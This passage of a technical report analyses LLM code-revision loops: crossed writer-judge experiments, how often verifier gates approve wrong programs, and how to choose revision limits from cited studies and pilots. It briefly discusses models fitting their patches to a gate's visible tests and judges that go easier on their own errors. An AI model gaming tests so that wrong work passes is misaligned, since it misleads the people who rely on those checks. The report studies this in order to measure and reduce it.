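Separating draft quality, judging ability and convincing errors requires a crossed experiment, in which every model judges every model's drafts. For a loop like the one in the ASP study, it would work as follows:

1. Each model writes a first draft for the same set of tasks. The solver runs every draft, and a reference check labels it right or wrong.
2. The tester analyses drafts that do not compile separately, because almost any gate can refuse them.
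3. Every model judges every remaining draft, including its own. It sees the task, the program and the solver's output, but not the author's name or any earlier conversation. The prompt is the same for all.
4. For each pair of writer and judge, the tester records the share of wrong drafts approved (*m*) and the share of right drafts approved (*t*).

Testing several verifiers on code from the same model shows which verifier is best. If one verifier checks code from several models, its results show which model's errors it is most likely to accept as correct.

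A hypothetical example shows why the full set of pairs matters. Model A gets 90% of its drafts right and model B gets 40%. Both approve 95% of correct drafts.

| | Judged by A | Judged by B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's drafts** | misses 40% of errors; false-accept rate 4.5% | misses 50% of errors; false-accept rate 5.5% |
| **B's drafts** | misses 15% of errors; false-accept rate 19.1% | misses 35% of errors; false-accept rate 35.6% |

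A catches more errors than B in both sets of drafts. A misses 40% of the errors in its own drafts and B misses 35% in its own, but A's rate is higher only because its errors are harder to spot. The ASP study has only the equivalent of these two self-judging cells (top left and bottom right), which on their own make B look like the stricter judge.

The other two cells pair each model's drafts with the other model as judge. Using A to judge B's drafts would cut the false-accept rate from 35.6% to 19.1%. Keeping B as the judge but giving it A's drafts would cut it to 5.5%, so in this example better drafts would help more than a better judge.

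The judges in the table are also more lenient toward their own errors, missing 37.5% of them on average, compared with 32.5% of the other model's. With real data, a regression like the one in *Verification Mirage* can estimate this difference while accounting for the judge and the writer. It should also account for the task, since some tasks produce errors that every judge misses.

The number of wrong drafts limits how precisely the miss rate can be estimated. Estimating a rate near 30% to within ten points takes about 80 wrong drafts for each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 139 wrong first drafts across the 1,000 ASP problems, and some of those drafts did not compile. A test with stronger models would therefore need harder problems or more of them.

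Two earlier studies did parts of this experiment. Crupi and colleagues paired each code-writing model with each judge model, but they used older models and didn't show the judges any test results. Lu and colleagues paired 12 models as solvers and judges in the same way, but they included no programming tasks and judged only single answers, not revisions.

The test should include drafts from later rounds as well as first drafts, because later drafts respond to the judge's own objections. Some of these later drafts should be presented twice, once in a fresh conversation and once with the loop's earlier messages. Comparing the verdicts would show whether a judge is more lenient when it can see the earlier rounds.

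## Setting the limit on revisions

A higher revision limit gives a loop more chances both to find a correct program and to approve a wrong one. The most direct study of revision limits mainly measured the first effect and found little benefit beyond three or four revisions.

### Six set-ups with ten revisions each

*Is Three the Magic Number?*, published in July 2026, tested six set-ups with up to ten revisions per task. Each set-up used three models: Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and GPT-4o-mini. For each revision, the table shows the percentage increase in completed tasks from the previous step, averaged over the models.

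| Revision | Plain chat loop, writing tests | INTERVENOR, writing code | CASCADE, writing tests | OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code | OpenCodeInterpreter, without tests in the first prompt | LDB, translating code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 266.7 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 871.4 | 31.7 |
| 2nd | 92.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 11.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4th | 12.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
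| 5th | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 6th | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 7th | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 8th | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 9th | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10th | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that the first three to four revisions bring most of the achievable gain, and that improvements fall to almost nothing soon after the fifth to seventh. Compounding the averages in the table gives a similar result, with three revisions achieving roughly 67–97% of the gain from ten, depending on the set-up, and four achieving 81–98%. The first revision also added the most in Arimbur's Python experiments.

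The two OpenCodeInterpreter columns show how much the gain from the first revision depends on the first prompt. In one version, the first prompt included the tests. In the other, the model got information about the tests only through feedback, and the first revision increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold. The two versions differ little from the third revision on. A large gain from the first revision can therefore mean that the first prompt left out something the model needed.

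For each tool, the three models' curves had similar shapes, even when they started far apart. The researchers infer that the tool's feedback and checks affect repair more than the choice of model does. A limit that suits one tool may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

The study has three main limitations. It used low-cost models, and the researchers expect that more capable models may need fewer revisions. They did not repeat every run, so gains of a few tenths of a percent in the later steps may be noise. A task usually counted as complete when it passed automated checks such as compilation and tests, which incorrect programs can also pass.

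Large tasks can need more revisions than these averages suggest. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026) describes a loop that writes tests for firmware, the low-level software that starts up hardware. Small and medium builds took a median of two or three iterations, but large builds took a median of 4 to 9.5, depending on the configuration. Some of those iterations only improved test coverage after the code compiled. Even so, a limit of four would have cut short at least half of the large builds in the slowest configuration.

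### When later revisions lack information

A loop can stop improving because the feedback lacks information the model needs. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the code that throws exceptions, which signal that something has gone wrong, from 304 Java methods. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B had to restore this code so that the developers' own tests passed, and it could revise up to four times using compiler and test errors.

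Most of the successful repairs came in the first revision. Zhong and colleagues attribute the small gains from later revisions to missing context that error messages don't supply. In one failed program, the model called `getErrorMessage()`, but the project's method was `getMessage()`. A compiler can report that `getErrorMessage()` doesn't exist without giving the correct name.

The researchers also tested a prompt with more information about the project, such as the available methods and the lines that each test runs. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed the developers' tests.

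| Prompt | First draft | After up to four revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Method and tests only | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| With project information | 85.9% | 96.0% |

First drafts written with the extra information did better than drafts revised four times without it. If a loop stalls after one or two revisions, adding the missing information to the prompt may help more than raising the limit.

A loop can also start over instead of continuing to revise. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes an exponential decline in the effectiveness of repeated debugging. Its method clears the conversation at a point calculated for each model and starts again from the original task, within a total of six attempts. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague requests for improvement were very unlikely to produce correct code if the first three or four iterations had not. With such requests, one model's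 code grew to more than 40 times its original length.

### Why extra attempts cannot overcome a weak gate

A completion curve shows how many runs the verifier has approved after each revision, but not how many of those approvals are wrong. The difference is easiest to see if we assume that every attempt is independent and that the loop stops at the first approval.

Let *a* be the chance that a draft is right and approved, *s* the chance that it is approved, right or wrong, and *N* the largest number of drafts. The first approval comes on draft *k*, and is right, with probability (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1) × *a*, because the gate must first refuse *k* − 1 drafts. Adding these probabilities for all *N* drafts gives the chance that the run ends with a right program:

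*S* = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that generates *N* programs and picks one of the approved ones at random. The part in the second brackets is the chance that the gate approves anything, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the chance that an approved draft is right. Extra attempts do not change it, so *S* can never exceed *a*/*s*. Only better drafts or a better gate can raise *a*/*s*.

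The false-accept rate on a single task stays the same no matter how many attempts the loop allows, but across a mix of easy and hard tasks, it rises as the revision limit increases.

### Easy and hard tasks together

Suppose a model gets 80% of its drafts right on half the tasks and 5% on the other half. The gate approves 95% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
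| Draft is right and approved (*a*) | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| Draft is wrong and approved | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Draft is approved (*s*) | 0.78 | 0.1425 |
| Highest possible success (*a*/*s*) | 97.4% | 33.3% |

On a hard task, two out of three approvals are wrong. This barely matters after one draft, because the gate has approved few hard tasks. With more drafts, the results for the whole set are:

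| Drafts allowed | Approved and right | Approved and wrong | Not approved | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 5.8% | 53.9% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 10.0% | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 13.6% | 32.1% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 19.2% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 27.5% | 10.7% | 30.8% |
| No limit | 65.4% | 34.6% | 0% | 34.6% |

The false-accept rate rises as revisions continue, even though the model and the gate stay the same. Nearly all the easy tasks pass the gate within three drafts and leave the loop. The hard ones remain, and each new draft is another chance for the gate to approve a wrong program.

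A completion curve for this loop would rise from 46% with one draft to 89% with ten, but only about half of the additional approvals are correct.

The average success rate doesn't show this mix of difficulties. In Iyengar's example, Llama 3 8B has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 math problems. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

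### When another attempt costs more than it earns

The best limit depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. The scoring used earlier for the ASP counts subtracts *c* times as many points for a wrong approval as it adds for a right one. With no penalty for extra drafts, the best number of drafts in the example is three if *c* is 1, two if *c* is 2, and one (no revision) if *c* is 4. If *c* is above about 7, even the first draft loses more points than it gains. If *c* is below 0.5, every extra draft raises the score, because a hard task yields one right approval for every two wrong ones.

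Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2024 by varying the penalty for a wrong approval in their HumanEval experiment. When the penalty was four times the reward for a right approval, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. The calculation treated computing as free, so the number was low only because of wrong approvals.

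As in the example, the false-accept rate rose with the number of attempts because most HumanEval tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference that Stroebl and colleagues could not explain. These models are long out of date, and the attempts were independent, so five is not a recommended limit for a current revision loop.

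### Measured error rates before and after revision

Three studies of real loops provide enough data to compare approved first drafts with the approvals that revision added.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) tested patches for 449 reported problems in Python projects. The gate was a test that a model wrote from the problem report, and the reference check was the project's own hidden tests. If the first patch failed the gate, the model could revise the patch or the test for up to 15 iterations.

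Zhong and colleagues used the developers' tests as the gate and automatically generated tests as a stricter check. The figures below follow from the published pass rates, assuming that revision started from the same first drafts.

In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. The gate checked only whether the program ran.

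The last column gives the break-even cost, calculated as before but only for the approvals that revision added.

| Loop | Wrong among approved first drafts | Wrong among approvals added by revision | Wrong among all approvals | Break-even cost of the extra approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python patches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 14 of 22 (64%) | 25.5% | 0.57 |
| Python patches, GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 35.9% | 0.69 |
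| Java exceptions, with project information | 11.9% | 68% | 17.8% | 0.47 |
| Java exceptions, method and tests only | 13.4% | 27% | 15.1% | 2.7 |
| Eurostat programs | 15 of 70 (21%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 23.3% | 2.3 |

In all five rows, the approvals added by revision were wrong more often than the approved first drafts. The difference is small for the Eurostat programs and could be due to chance. In three rows, most of the added approvals were wrong, so revision was worthwhile there only if a wrong approval did less harm than a correct one did good.

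The overall false-accept rate hides much of this because first drafts make up most of the approvals. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate rose by less than four percentage points, although nearly two-thirds of the approvals added by revision were wrong. Eight of the added approvals were correct, but one of those problems already had a correct patch that the gate had rejected, and revision broke two other correct patches. The net gain was five solved problems out of the 220 that went through revision.

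These error rates could be due to harder tasks or to the model fitting its code to the gate's tests. Ahmed and colleagues tried to prevent such fitting by hiding the test and telling Claude only whether its patch had passed. Fewer patches then passed, but 8 of the 14 that did were still wrong. Fitting the code to a visible test therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the numbers are too small to estimate how much it contributes.

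None of these studies reports a false-accept rate for each revision. They show that revised drafts need their own check, but they don't show after how many revisions the loop should stop.

### Revisions are not independent attempts

The formula for *S* assumes independent attempts, but each revision depends on the previous draft and its feedback, which can help the model or anchor it to a bad approach. The formula therefore shows how a gate limits success, but it can't predict how many revisions are best to allow.

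Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a stopping rule that allows for this dependence. It uses the chance *α* that a revision corrects a wrong draft and the chance *β* that it breaks a right one. If *b* is the chance that the current draft is right, another revision changes expected accuracy by:

(1 − *b*)*α* − *bβ*

The loop should revise as long as this is positive, which is when *b* is below *α*/(*α* + *β*). Wu and colleagues estimate *α* and *β* from at most 300 labelled pairs of drafts, one from before a revision and one from after, and *b* from eight verifier votes on each draft.

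They tested the rule mainly on small models and school mathematics problems. In an ordinary loop with Qwen2.5-3B, *α* was 42% and *β* was 2%, so revising made sense if the current answer was less than 95% likely to be right. In a stress test that gave the model a corrupted copy of the problem when it revised, *α* was 32% and *β* was 79%, which lowered the threshold to 29%.

| Procedure | Ordinary loop | Stress test |
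|---|---|---|
| No revision | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Always revise five times | 87.5% | 11.6% |
| Stop when a majority of votes approve | not reported | 69.0% |
| Stopping rule of Wu and colleagues | 84.5% | 72.2% |

Wu and colleagues' main result is that, in the stress test, their rule gained 60.6 points over revising five times regardless of the verdict. A verifier-gated loop stops once the gate approves, so stopping on a majority vote is a closer comparison, and the rule's gain over that was 3.2 points. In the ordinary loop, the rule did worse than revising five times.

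The rule still helps decide what to do with refused drafts. If the gate rarely refuses correct drafts, *b* is low after a refusal and another revision is usually worth trying. If the gate refuses many correct ones, revision can do more harm than good, as it did for three models on the credulous questions in the ASP study. The rule also assumes that the loop delivers its current draft when it stops, even if the gate refused it. A loop that delivers only approved drafts has to count a stop after a refusal as a non-approval.

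### Choosing the limit from a labelled pilot

A pilot is a trial on a sample of tasks, with a reference check for the results. Iyengar used pilots, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task, to decide how to divide a budget between models, attempts and checks. On new tasks, the best version of the method for each setting came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Those experiments used independent attempts, so a pilot for a revision loop should run the loop instead of relying on the formula.

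1. **Choose representative tasks.** Sample them from normal use, including hard ones, and set half aside for step 7. Run each task several times if the budget allows.

2. **Run the loop with a generous limit, such as ten revisions.** Save every draft, the gate's decision and the cost. A single pilot then covers every lower limit as well. A run that won approval on its fourth draft, for example, would have ended without approval under a limit of two revisions. This works only if the model does not know the limit.

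3. **Label every approved output with the reference check.** Each run has at most one, so this takes far fewer labels than checking every draft.

4. **Count the new approvals after each number of revisions.** List the right ones, the wrong ones and the runs still without approval. A cumulative false-accept rate alone can hide a late revision that adds mostly wrong programs.

5. **Put a value on each outcome.** Decide how much a wrong approval costs compared with what a right one earns, then add the cost of each draft and of a run that ends without approval. Calculate the total for every limit, including no revisions, and choose the highest. If every total is worse than not using the loop, improve the model, the prompt or the gate first.

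6. **Adjust the strictness of the gate at the same time, if possible.** In one of Iyengar's tests on software patches, a gate reduced the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1% when the system had only one attempt, because it refused correct patches with no second chance. The best settings were no gate for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one from four. That test counted a wrong patch and a missing one as equally bad, so a user who fears wrong patches more would want a stricter gate.

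7. **Check the choice on the tasks set aside.** Late revisions produce few approvals, which makes their error rates uncertain. With 14 wrong out of 22, as in the Claude patches, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 80%. Combine several late revisions if necessary, and choose the lower limit when two totals are too close to separate.

8. **Repeat the pilot whenever the model changes.** A new model can change both the number of wrong drafts and how easily they pass the gate. In Iyengar's tests, small pilots that used only the oldest coding systems badly underestimated the success of later ones. Changes to the gate, the feedback, the prompt or the kind of task also call for a new pilot.
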